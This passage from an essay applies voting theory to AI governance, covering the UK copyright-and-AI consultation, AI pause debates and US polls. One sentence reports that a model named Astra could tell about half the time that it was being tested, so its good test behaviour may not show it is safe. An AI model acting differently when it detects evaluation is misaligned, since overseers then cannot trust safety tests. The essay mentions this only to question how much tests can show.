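The four scenarios don't cover every feasible policy either. A country that licensed its own developers strictly, without a treaty and without taking over their work, wouldn't fit neatly into any of them, and neither would a project run jointly by several countries. The scenarios also overlap in time, because governments could build an off switch while regulation was still light, or threaten sabotage against a US national project. Barnett and Scher reached their conclusion by argument, without a vote.

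### The UK's options on copyright and AI

The UK government came closer to holding a vote. From December 2024 to February 2025, it asked the public how copyright law should treat AI training, which often involves copying protected books, pictures and music. In this debate, "licensing" means getting permission from the copyright owner, not from the government. A "data mining exception" would let developers copy works for automated analysis, including AI training, without that permission.

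The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gave the shares for people who used the online survey. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the preferences of people who replied by email.

| Option, in the government's words | Online survey | With emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0. "Do nothing (status quo): copyright and related laws remain as they are" | 7% | 10% |
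| 1. "Strengthen copyright requiring licensing in all cases" | 88% | 81% |
| 2. "A broad data mining exception" | 0.5% | lowest, no figure |
| 3. "A data mining exception with opt-out and transparency measures" | 3% | 3% |

The "opt-out" in option 3 would let copyright owners withhold their works. This was the government's preferred option when the consultation opened.

The survey drew 11,520 responses and option 1 won with 81 per cent, but the theorem may not show that option 1 was almost certainly correct, because the survey asked people which option they preferred. The government's aims were to give copyright owners control, to give developers access to data and to make the use of works more transparent. A novelist who fears for her income and a developer who needs data can both answer the survey honestly without judging which option best meets all three aims. Most respondents from the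 creative industries wanted option 1, while most from the technology sector wanted option 2 or 3. The UK government acknowledged that the result partly reflected how many creators had replied. A survey with more replies from software companies could have had a different winner.

The responses weren't independent either. More than 3,000 of them used templates that interested organisations had written and distributed. Even if all 3,000 came through the online survey and backed option 1, removing them would leave option 1 with about 83 per cent of the remaining online responses, so it would still come first. But those remaining responses wouldn't be independent, since a campaign also influences people who write in their own words.

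The list also left out several policies that respondents suggested. The most popular was a "focused exception" for purposes such as scientific research or finding harmful content online. It could let a laboratory analyse published papers without letting a company train a song generator on other people's music. Some respondents suggested a broad exception combined with a levy, so that developers could use any work they had lawful access to but would have to pay for it. The published shares don't show how many respondents would have chosen the focused exception if it had been listed. Some supporters of option 1 might have preferred it, and so might many researchers who chose option 2 or 3.

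The omission affected the evidence Parliament received after the consultation closed. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of the economic effects of reform, covered only the four original options, because the others needed more work before officials could estimate their effects. Parliament therefore received an economic assessment of a broad exception that hardly anyone wanted. The accompanying report gave only a short account, which the government called illustrative, of the focused exception's possible effects.

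The listed options also overlapped. Many supporters of option 1 were content with existing copyright law but wanted it better enforced, mainly by making developers disclose what they had trained on. The UK government wrote that copyright law under option 1 would be largely the same as under option 0. Somebody who wanted the existing law plus disclosure could reasonably have chosen either option.

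Option 3 was harder to place because its effect depended on how well the opt-out worked. Sony Music Entertainment argued that without a working opt-out, option 3 would be the same as option 2. Several AI developers expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would have little effect, and the government thought the result might then not be very different from the status quo. A vote for option 3 could therefore have been a vote for something close to option 2 or to option 0, and respondents had no good way to predict which.

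The European Commission was more cautious in its autumn 2026 consultation on copyright and generative AI. It said the measures it described were neither an exhaustive list nor a sign of its preferences, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). That is probably the better practice for a consultation, which can collect new ideas as well as opinions on old ones, but it makes the responses harder to treat as votes.

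In March 2026 the UK government dropped its preference for option 3, decided not to pursue option 2 for the time being, and didn't adopt option 1 either. It put off any change to the rules for models trained abroad and proposed to develop best practice on disclosure before considering legislation. It also promised to gather more evidence on the alternatives respondents had suggested.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July but had not clearly set out a policy by late October, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026). A University of Cambridge report published in December found that the government had still not formally ruled out a data mining exception for commercial AI, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026). While ministers decide, copyright law remains as it was, which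 is option 0. The government had originally judged that option 0 could not meet its aims, and 10 per cent of respondents chose it.

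## Whether exactly one policy is right

List and Goodin assumed that exactly one option on the menu is correct. This assumption can be false even if the menu contains every feasible policy, because there may be no right answer, several options may be equally right, or the options may be right to different degrees.

Some philosophers believe that nothing makes one answer to a question of value better than another. If that is true of policies, the competence condition has no meaning, because no option is correct. A large electorate would still produce the same winner every time, so a stable result is no evidence that the question has a correct answer.

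Being unable to rank two policies is different from judging them equal. Suppose a member can't rank licensing and notification, because licensing is safer and notification leaves researchers freer. She can check whether she thinks they are equal by imagining a small improvement to one of them, such as a licensing office that decides in 80 days instead of 90. If the two were exactly equal, the improved licensing policy would be better than notification. If she still can't rank them, they weren't equal, and she probably has no way to trade safety off against freedom. A committee in her position might have no correct option, although some options could still be clearly wrong.

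### Two good policies and a bad one

Suppose that licensing and stopping are equally good and that notification is far too weak. Each member votes for licensing with probability 0.28, stopping with probability 0.28 and notification with probability 0.44. In a committee of 101, notification wins about 19 times in 20. If the votes match the probabilities, 56 per cent of the members vote for a good policy, but the committee adopts the bad one. The same thing can happen when a ballot lists two versions of one policy, but licensing and stopping are different policies.

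The figure of 56 per cent is low, because two of the three options are good and a member who voted at random would choose a good one two thirds of the time. If members choose a good option more often than that, a large vote is almost certain to pick one, because the bad option gets less than a third of the votes and at least one good option gets more than a third.

With two bad options this protection disappears. If each member votes for each of the two good options with probability 0.28, and for the bad ones with probabilities 0.40 and 0.04, each member picks a good option 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random voting. But a large group would still almost certainly choose a bad option.

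Better judgment doesn't necessarily help, because no evidence favours one of two equally good policies over the other. Suppose that 60 of 100 members recognise the two good policies and each toss a coin to choose between them, while the other 40 all vote for the same bad policy. The 60 will split roughly 30 to 30, and the bad policy will win more than 98 per cent of the time.

We can extend the theorem to several correct options by changing the competence condition to require that at least one good option be more likely to get each vote than any bad option. A very large group will then almost certainly choose a good option, though we may not be able to predict which one. Suppose licensing and stopping are the good options and each gets a vote with probability 0.35, while notification gets it with probability 0.30. By Braha and de Aguiar's limit for tied options, licensing and stopping will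 each win about half the time, and this uncertainty is harmless because both are good.

### Scores instead of right and wrong

Two different policies will hardly ever be exactly equal. Much more often, one is slightly better than another and both are much better than a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graded model for such cases, in which a number V(a, s) gives the value of option a in state s. The state consists of the facts that determine how good the options are.

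The model measures a group's performance by the expected value of its decision, which is the average value of the winning option, weighted by probability:

expected value = Σₛ P(s) × Σₐ P(a wins, given s) × V(a, s).

List and Goodin's standard is the special case in which V is 1 for the correct option and 0 for every other. The expected value is then the probability that the group is correct. Other values of V can represent some mistakes as worse than others. For example, a government might think it much worse to approve a dangerous AI model than to refuse a safe one.

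Suppose we know the state, and in it stopping is worth 100, licensing 98 and notification 20. The table compares one member's choice with a very large group's for three sets of voting probabilities.

| Probabilities for stop, license and notify | One member picks the best | One member's expected score | Large group picks the best | Large group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.45 | 67.7 | almost always | 100 |
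| 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 | 0.40 | 87.1 | almost never | 98 |
| 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44 | 0.28 | 64.2 | almost never | 20 |

In the second row, members tend to confuse the two good policies. Adding voters lowers the chance of choosing the best policy from 0.40 to almost nothing, so the group does much worse by the simple standard. Its expected score still rises from 87.1 to 98, which is an improvement by the graded standard, because the group loses only the 2 points that separate stopping from licensing.

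In the third row, the members' votes split between the two good policies, and the large group loses 80 points. Even a committee of 101 that broke ties by lot would have an expected score of only about 24. If it instead picked one member at random and let her decide, its expected score would be 64.2.

The graded standard makes near-ties less worrying. A committee might need hundreds or thousands of voters to tell which of two similar policies is better, but it doesn't need that precision if the policies are worth 100 and 98. It still needs members to be more likely to vote for one of the two than for the bad policy.

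### Facts that nobody knows yet

The scores of 100, 98 and 20 make sense if the next generation of AI models is dangerous. If the models are harmless, a halt mostly wastes time and notification burdens developers the least. The next table adds invented scores for that case.

| Policy | Models are dangerous | Models are harmless | Expected score at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100 | 30 | 65 |
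| License | 98 | 80 | 89 |
| Notify | 20 | 100 | 60 |

Licensing isn't the best policy in either case, so a committee that chooses it is certain to be wrong if the correct option is whatever would turn out best. But licensing has the highest expected score whenever the probability of danger is between about 20 and 96 per cent, so it is clearly the sensible choice for a committee that thinks the two cases equally likely.

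The committee could instead ask which policy is best given its evidence. If the evidence supports even odds that the models are dangerous, the one right answer is licensing, however the committee votes. The theorem can apply to this question. But the vote can't show whether the models are dangerous, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even all the available evidence may not settle what is true.

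Governments face a similar "evidence dilemma", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

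In the table, acting too early by stopping harmless models loses 70 points compared with the best policy, and waiting too long by only requiring notification for dangerous models loses 80. Licensing loses at most 20, which makes it a good compromise here. That result depends on the table's numbers, which would have to be different if the licensing office approved every application or none.

### A pause alone and a pause with others

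The value of a policy can also depend on what other governments do. Suppose a pause by one country scores 100 if rival countries follow it and 20 if they don't, while licensing scores 60 either way. If q is the probability that rivals would follow, the pause has an expected score of 20 + 80q, which exceeds 60 when q is above one half. Two members who agree on all the scores could still vote differently if one puts q at 0.3 and the other at 0.7.

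Opponents of acting alone usually say that rivals won't follow. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes stopping regardless of what others do, a policy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarised Alexander as arguing that a global pause probably won't happen, so people who worry about AI should also prepare to make it safe without one, and that stopping alone would wreck those preparations.

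Mowshowitz accepted that this would be true if everyone who worried about AI stopped, but he thought the effect of a few more people stopping could go either way. He also argued that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. That moral argument applies regardless of what rivals do, so it would raise the pause's score in both cases. If the duty to stop is absolute, no finite score can represent it, so the graded model doesn't fit.

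A country might also be able to slow down without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of models to learn from, so the gap might not change much. But the analysis covers slowdowns and delayed releases, not a complete halt, which would use up any lead if it lasted long enough.

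A pause that binds every country would avoid this problem. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary argument on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause proposes that the United States and China monitor each other's data centers. They would agree beforehand on a red line that starts the pause and green lines that end it. Rodriguez (2026) explained in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies are unlikely to manage a pause by themselves, because every week that one company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers. None wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer.

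Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* reports the objection that a coordinated pause wouldn't last because the United States and China are each too afraid of falling behind the other. The Chinese experts in Qi's article said that both sides of the American debate about slowing down wanted to contain China, a suspicion that would probably make an agreement harder to reach.

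In *This Time Is Always Different*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson raised objections to a pause that would apply even if every country obeyed it. He argued that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. He also thought that a committee allowed to delay a change until it seemed good would probably block it indefinitely, and that the powers needed to enforce a global pause were frighteningly large. His point about learning is weaker if, as Alexander's supporter suggests, people can keep using existing models while companies stop training new ones.

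These writers disagree about different numbers in the model. Johnson's view implies that a pause by one country deserves a low score if rivals carry on, while ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that a slowdown, at least, deserves a higher one. The argument in Mint implies that q is low. If Hanson is right, even a pause that everyone joined would be worth much less than 100. If it were worth less than 60, licensing would be better whatever rivals did. A vote for or against a pause doesn't show which of these numbers a member had in mind.

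The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that an AI company should stop training more capable models but resume if its pause didn't lead others to pause. A country could do the same. Suppose this trial pause is worth 100 if rivals follow and 50 if they don't, because the country loses some time before it resumes training under licenses. If rivals follow with probability q, the expected score is 50 + 50q, which is higher than licensing's 60 if q is above 0.2. A member who thinks rivals will probably carry on could therefore still vote for a trial pause.

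The best policy could depend on the vote itself. Suppose that rivals would follow an unconditional pause with probability 0.7 if it won by a landslide, because they would expect it to last, but with probability 0.4 if it won narrowly. The pause's expected score would be 76 after a landslide and 52 after a narrow win. If licensing scored 60, the pause would be the right choice after a landslide and the wrong one after a narrow win. This violates the requirement that the correct option be independent of the vote. Members could avoid the problem by voting on what to do if the rest of the world knew nothing about the count, but that is a less useful question.

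### Writing the conditions into the policy

A defender of the theorem could reply that "a pause" has no fixed value only because the description is incomplete. If the ballot stated what the government would do in every circumstance, each policy would have a definite expected score on the evidence, and one of them would be best.

This is mostly right. Suppose the government will learn whether rivals have stopped training and whether safety tests have found danger. A full policy specifies whether to notify, license or stop in each of the four possible circumstances. For example, a policy could be to stop if rivals have stopped and tests have found danger, to license if only one of these is true, and to notify if neither is.

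Any two such policies exclude each other, and one of them has the highest expected score unless there is an exact tie. But there are now 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 policies instead of three. In general, k rules and m yes-or-no conditions produce k raised to the power 2ᵐ policies. A third condition would bring the number to 3⁸, or 6,561.

Many of these policies will be nearly tied. Suppose two of them differ only in what happens when rivals have stopped but tests have found nothing, a case with a probability of 5 per cent. If one policy is 10 points better in that case, its expected score is only half a point higher. Having more options can also make the best one much harder to find. By Chierichetti's cube rule, going from three options to 81 multiplies the minimum number of voters needed by 27³, or 19,683, even if the closest options are no closer than before.

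Choosing a policy that is half a point worse than the best hardly matters. The larger risk is vote splitting, as in the vote of 28, 28 and 44. Members who agree on the main point may scatter their votes among dozens of versions of it, while the supporters of a bad policy with a simple name all vote for a single option.

A policy can also only use conditions that officials can check. According to a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, the International AI Safety Report highlights "if-then" safety commitments. A company could promise, for example, to add particular safeguards if tests show that its model has a certain dangerous ability. Such a promise depends on the tests. Rodriguez reported that Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, could tell around half the time that it was being tested, so its good behavior in tests may not show that it is safe.

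Adding a rule to the earlier table shows how much this matters. Under the new rule, developers need only notify the government, but must stop if tests find danger. If tests are perfect, the rule scores 100 whether or not the models are dangerous. If tests miss half of the dangerous models but never raise a false alarm, it scores 60 when models are dangerous and 100 when they are harmless. At even odds, its expected score is 80, compared with 89 for licensing. It scores higher than licensing only if tests miss fewer than about 27 per cent of dangerous models.

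Conditions about rivals are hard to check too, but because the evidence can be ambiguous. Irving pointed out that a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier for a company to accept than a plain one, because the company would have to act on that evidence. A government would have to decide whether a rival that stopped its largest training runs but continued with smaller ones had followed its example.

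The committee could keep its ballot short by including only the conditions that make a large difference. In the earlier example, where rivals were as likely to follow the pause as not, promising to resume if they didn't follow raised the pause's expected score from 60 to 75. A condition worth 10 points in a circumstance with a 1 per cent probability would add only a tenth of a point. But somebody has to estimate these probabilities before the ballot, and members who disagree about whether rivals would follow a pause will also disagree about which conditions to include.

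## How splitting and merging options changes the winner

Adding a condition to a policy or removing one can change the number of options on a committee's ballot. Under plurality rule, this can change the winner even if nobody changes her mind about AI.

### One electorate, three ballots

Suppose that 10,000 people vote on licensing, compute thresholds, a pause, voluntary standards and no new rules, and that licensing is the correct policy. The chair can list the five policies separately or merge some of them. Each share below is the probability that any one voter chooses that option.

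| Ballot | Expected shares | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Five options | Licensing 18%, compute thresholds 16%, pause 14%, voluntary standards 30%, no new rules 22% | Voluntary standards |
| Three options | Binding limits 48%, voluntary standards 30%, no new rules 22% | Binding limits |
| Two options | Binding limits 48%, no binding limits 52% | No binding limits |

"Binding limits" means licensing, compute thresholds or a pause. "No binding limits" means voluntary standards or no new rules. With 10,000 voters, each of these winners is almost certain, because even the narrowest expected lead, 4 percentage points on the two-option ballot, is 400 votes, while the lead typically varies by only about 100.

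Licensing is part of the winning option only on the three-option ballot, and the committee would still have to decide which limit to adopt. If it held another vote among the three limits, the people who wanted no limits would vote too. If 30 of their 52 percentage points went to compute thresholds as the lightest burden, compute thresholds would have 46 per cent and licensing at most 40.

I have assumed that a merged option gets the sum of its parts' votes, which may be false. A voter who wants licensing may think a pause would be a disaster and reject "binding limits" because it could include one. If 10 of licensing's 18 points moved to voluntary standards for this reason, voluntary standards would win the three-option ballot 40 to 38. The assumption is most plausible when supporters of each part think the other parts are nearly as good.

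The chair could also help licensing by splitting its rivals. She could list standards written by companies separately from standards written by a government agency, and split "no new rules" by whether local governments may still regulate AI. If the votes divide evenly, these four options get 15, 15, 11 and 11 per cent, and licensing comes first with 18.

On this seven-option ballot, the voters meet the competence condition because each is more likely to choose licensing than any other single option. The same voters fail it on the five-option ballot, even though their opinions haven't changed. Whether an electorate is competent to choose an AI policy therefore depends on both the voters and how the ballot divides the policies.

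### Why one half is the dividing line

Let p be the correct option's share of the vote, and still assume that a merged option receives the sum of its parts' votes. The wrong options together have a share of 1 − p, so merging any of them can't produce an option with more than that.

- If p is above 1/2, then 1 − p is below 1/2, and the correct option beats every possible merger.
- If p is 1/2 or less, the chair can merge all the wrong options into one. That option has 1 − p, which is at least as large as p, so the correct option doesn't beat it.

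The correct option therefore beats every possible merger of wrong options only if its share exceeds one half. This agrees with the earlier formula c/(1 + c). Merging all the wrong options puts every mistake on the same option, so c equals 1 and the required competence is 1/2.

If each voter is right more than half the time, Condorcet's theorem already covers the case, because we can treat the vote as the correct option against everything else. List and Goodin's plurality theorem extends the result to voters who are right less than half the time, and only their success depends on how the ballot divides the wrong options. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the chair could merge licensing and the pause into "no training without official permission, or no training at all". A large group would then almost certainly choose the merged option over the correct compute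 threshold, by about 60 to 40.

The chair can also make an unpopular correct option win by splitting the wrong options into pieces that are each smaller than its share, p. If the pieces are equal, this takes more than (1 − p)/p of them. For licensing at 18 per cent, (1 − p)/p is about 4.6, so five pieces of 16.4 per cent would be enough. Voters may not divide this evenly, though.

Under plurality rule, splitting the correct option into enough versions can make it lose unless voters are certain to choose correctly. If it has 90 per cent of the vote and its only rival has 10, the chair can list it as ten versions with 9 per cent each, and the rival wins. Some other voting methods resist this kind of splitting.

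Merging options can also produce a landslide, which Goodin and Estlund thought easier to trust than a narrow win. If the chair offered only "no new rules" and "some kind of standards or limits", our electorate would vote 78 to 22 for the second. That would be good evidence that people wanted something done, but it wouldn't help the committee choose among the four policies the winning option contains.

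### Estlund's disjunction problem

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, made a related objection to a common argument for voters' competence. Defenders of the jury theorem often say that voters must be at least slightly better than random. With three options, A, B and C, of which A is correct, that seems to allow us to assume that a voter chooses A with probability 0.34 and each of the others with probability 0.33. Now suppose we offer voters a choice between A and "B or C" instead. Random choice would be right half the time, so by the same reasoning we could assume that a voter chooses A with probability above 0.5, even though voters know no more than they did before.

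He called this the disjunction problem. A disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or". His main illustration is the story of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man can touch only one part of the animal. If someone asks them whether it is an elephant, "no" means that it is a hippo, a rhino, a mule, a horse or something else. A coin flip would be right half the time. A thoughtful man who had felt only a leg might do much worse, because on his evidence some other animal is more likely.

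Estlund thought almost any political choice has this structure. A vote on whether to build a bridge over a channel leaves open whether it will have two lanes or four, and whether work will start now or later. He concluded that there is no "privileged way to count alternatives", and so no sense in which "better than random" is a modest assumption.

In our example, each voter chooses licensing with probability 0.18. That is worse than random on the five-option ballot, where a random choice would be right 20 per cent of the time, but better than random on the seven-option ballot, where it would be right about 14 per cent of the time. It is far worse than random on a ballot that offers only "licensing" and "not licensing".

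Estlund accepted the mathematics of the jury theorems, including List and Goodin's, but objected to assuming without evidence that voters are competent. He didn't claim that they are incompetent, and his objection doesn't prevent a researcher who has measured voters' probabilities of choosing each option on a particular ballot from applying the theorem to that ballot.

Estlund's own theory of democracy needs groups to choose better than at random. He defined random as a device that picks among the alternatives "however they are actually presented", and he argued for the group's competence from discussion, without relying on the jury theorem. For example, blind men who compare notes could work out that they have found an elephant, though none of them could alone. This argument avoids simply assuming that the group is competent, but his standard still depends on how many options are on the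 ballot. A group that picks the correct policy a quarter of the time does better than random among five options but worse than random in a yes-or-no vote, so a chair could help a group pass Estlund's test by making the list longer.

### Replies to the problem

One reply, mentioned earlier, is Dietrich and Spiekermann's suggestion that this kind of objection matters only when some options are much more specific than others. That answers the elephant example, since "elephant" is far more specific than "not an elephant". It would also rule out a ballot that put one detailed licensing scheme against everything else. It helps less with the choice between five options and seven, because a chair can divide the policies more or less finely while keeping the options on each list about equally specific.

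Another reply is to claim competence only for some kinds of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that competence always depends on the type of task. People are plausibly right more often than not across large classes of judgments, and wrong more often than not on some narrow ones, such as cases with lying witnesses. The description of the task can include the form of the ballot, so a defender could say, for example, that legislators are competent in yes-or-no votes on bills that a committee has already examined. This claim avoids the disjunction problem, but it needs evidence from votes of that type, and a legislator's record in those votes would tell us little about how well she would choose among five options.

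In *An epistemic theory of democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann defended the jury theorems by proposing interpretations of competence and independence that make the theorems apply more widely. They also assessed which political practices and institutions would make the most of democracy's ability to find the truth. I think this is the more promising direction because it treats competence partly as something institutions can improve. Better hearings might raise the probability that a member chooses licensing from 0.18 to 0.35, but the chair's decisions about merging the other options would still matter unless that probability rose above 0.50.

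### Whether any division has priority

Perhaps each AI policy that a legislature can enact should count as one option. Parliament can pass a licensing act, but it can't pass "binding limits", which describes many possible acts. This seems to rule out the two-option and three-option ballots and leave the five policies as the natural list.

But the principle has an awkward result. Companies can follow voluntary standards without any new law, so for Parliament "voluntary standards" and "no new rules" may both mean passing nothing. If we count only what Parliament does, no new law gets 52 per cent, licensing 18, compute thresholds with reporting duties 16 and a pause 14. This way of counting favours the present law because it combines all the reasons for leaving the law alone into one option, while each way of changing it stays separate.

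The principle also allows far too much splitting. Parliament could enact any of the 625 versions of licensing described earlier. If licensing's supporters divided evenly among them, each version would get about 0.03 per cent of the vote.

Real legislatures avoid such lists by dividing their work in other ways, as Obernolte and Trahan did when they split one draft into 11 bills. If the same provisions can be one bill or 11, then what a legislature can enact doesn't determine how many options they count as.

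We could instead merge policies that would have nearly the same effects. We can apply this rule to some cases without knowing which policy is best. A license with an 80-day deadline and one with a 90-day deadline would work about equally well whether or not licensing is a good idea, so listing them separately would only split the vote. A pause and a compute threshold with reporting duties would have very different effects, so merging them would take away an important choice. People will disagree about the cases in between, often because they disagree about the policies themselves. Someone who thinks no developer could meet the safety standard will regard licensing and a pause as the same policy, while someone who expects most developers to pass will not.

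Estlund seems to be right that no single list of options is the correct one. Some lists are still better than others, since we can reject options that differ only in trivial details and options so vague that nobody knows what they would be voting for. Several reasonable lists usually remain, and the winner can depend on which one is used.

### Polls on who should oversee AI

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI policy with many different sets of options. Respondents give opinions or preferences, not necessarily judgments about a correct answer, but their answers split and merge as votes do.

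Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry came first, although its lead over the states was well within the poll's 3-point margin of error. The three government answers together received 61 per cent.

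In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling organisation, ran an online survey that offered only two options. It asked 1,007 likely voters whether companies should develop and follow their own safety standards or the federal government should set and enforce them. According to the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 62 per cent chose the government and 24 per cent the companies.

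The figures of 61 and 62 per cent are close partly by luck. The institute asked about safety standards rather than oversight in general, its government option mentioned only the federal government, and respondents couldn't choose to have no regulation. The interviews were also six months apart. Even so, the industry's first place in the Fox poll doesn't show that most voters want companies to oversee themselves.

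The answers to one question in the same institute's survey can be merged in two ways. Asked about state laws, 20 per cent thought states should be allowed to set their own AI regulations, 50 per cent thought they should be allowed to until Congress passes federal legislation, and 16 per cent thought they should not be allowed to. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, adds the first two figures and gives the result as 70 per cent who want states to keep some authority, either for now or permanently. Adding the last two instead gives 66 per cent who want state regulation to give way to federal law, either now or once Congress acts. Both sums are correct, so campaigners on either side could quote the one that suits them.

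### Polls on a pause or a ban

The institute also asked about three approaches to regulation, two at a time. "No regulation" left users responsible for any illegal activity. "Regulatory guardrails" required companies to build safety measures into their most advanced models. The "ban" outlawed building systems more powerful than today's until research had shown that they would be safe.

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
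|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails, 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | Guardrails, 66% to 21% | 13% |

Support for the ban was 63 per cent or 21 per cent, depending on the alternative offered. The guardrails option probably benefited from its description, which mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control but no drawbacks.

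There is no cycle here, so the order of the votes wouldn't matter. Since the same people answered all three questions, we can also estimate the result if they had seen all three options together. At least 44 per cent chose guardrails both times, because 78 and 66 add up to 44 more than 100. At most 21 per cent would have put the ban first, and at most 8 per cent would have put no regulation first. So guardrails would have won if people answered consistently.

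A longer list of options could still have reversed the result. Suppose guardrails had 66 per cent in a three-way vote and the ban had 21 per cent. If the pollster had divided guardrails into four options (licensing, testing, reporting duties and security rules) and their supporters had split evenly, each would have had 16.5 per cent and the ban would have come first.

The institute found a similar effect with data centers. A local ban won by 57 per cent to 21 when the alternative was to allow data centers with no AI-specific rules. An identically worded ban lost by 38 per cent to 47 when the alternative included guardrails.

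Other polls have asked about a halt as a single proposal, which usually makes it look more popular. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) surveyed 1,509 US adults in July and August 2025 on whether work on AI that "can outperform humans at most tasks" should pause until regulation is stronger. Of those surveyed, 67 per cent were in favor, 16 per cent were opposed and 17 per cent were not sure. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them.

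Support ranged from 82 and 67 per cent for a single proposal to 21 per cent when guardrails were the alternative, but the difference may not come entirely from the options offered, because the proposals also differed. Verasight's pause would end when regulations were in place, so someone who mainly wanted regulation could easily favor it, while the institute's ban would end only when research had shown that more powerful systems were safe. The ban would also stop systems slightly better than today's, whereas the statement that 82 per cent accepted covers only systems smarter than humans.

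CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 2,051 US adults who could choose to slow AI down. They preferred that option, and very few wanted to stop AI completely. Someone who wanted to slow AI could also have chosen the ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey when the only alternative was no regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, which reports a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, combines regulation and prohibition in its title, but the AI Policy Institute's respondents clearly distinguished them.

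### Polls on speed

Polls on the pace of AI differ in whether they let people answer that the pace is about right. Fox's survey in December 2025 did not offer that answer, and about 80 per cent favored careful development to manage risks over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a similar choice in the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, in which 77 per cent said that businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23 per cent preferred rapid advancement despite errors.

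The majorities were smaller when people could choose a middle answer. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that in January about 60 per cent of 1,005 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, about 30 per cent thought the pace was right and 6 per cent thought it too slow. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in October, 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

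When there are only two options, people who think the pace is about right have to pick one, and if most of them picked caution, that would explain the difference. The wording could also explain it, because someone can favor careful development and still think current development is careful enough, and only one of the Fox questions mentioned competition with China.

A "no" to a yes-or-no question often covers several opinions. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults whether the government is "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". In March, 74 per cent said no, up from 69 per cent in April 2025. That 74 per cent could include people who want licensing, a pause or only the enforcement of existing laws.

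### How to test the effect of the list

A pollster could separate the effect of the list from the effect of the wording with a split-sample experiment, which gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of the sample. One half would see licensing, compute thresholds, a pause, voluntary standards and no new rules. The other half would see "binding limits" in place of the first three. If a merged option receives all the votes its parts would have received, the share for "binding limits" should match the total for the three separate policies. With 500 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 points.

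None of these polls reports such a split. The AI Policy Institute came closest because it worded the data center ban identically each time, but it appears to have asked the same people every version, so their answers to one question may have influenced their answers to the next. The 19-point fall in support for the ban is too large to be sampling error, but we can't tell how much of it came from the new alternative and how much from having just answered a similar question.

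*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked respondents to rate their agreement with separate statements from 1 to 7 instead of choosing one option. One statement supported regulation that slows AI development, and another supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. People could agree with both, so support for a ban didn't reduce support for slowing down. The researchers then averaged the ratings of three statements into a score for slowing development and another three into a score for banning advanced AI, so the scores still depend on how they grouped the statements.

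## Choosing the level of a compute threshold

Sometimes a committee votes on a number instead of a policy. Suppose the committee has agreed that developers must notify the government of large training runs and now has to decide what counts as large. Its options are 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. These are mutually exclusive, because the rule can have only one lower limit. Each is ten times the one before, so we can also measure how far off a wrong answer is. If 10²⁵ is right, a vote for 10²⁶ is off by one step and a vote for 10²⁷ by two, but plurality rule doesn't take this difference into account.

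For one level to be correct, the committee needs a question whose answer doesn't depend on the vote. It could ask, "Which is the highest of these levels that would cover every model trained in 2027 that could carry out a major cyberattack on its own?" A higher level would miss some of those models, and a lower one would make more developers file papers about harmless models.

### Levels in force and proposed

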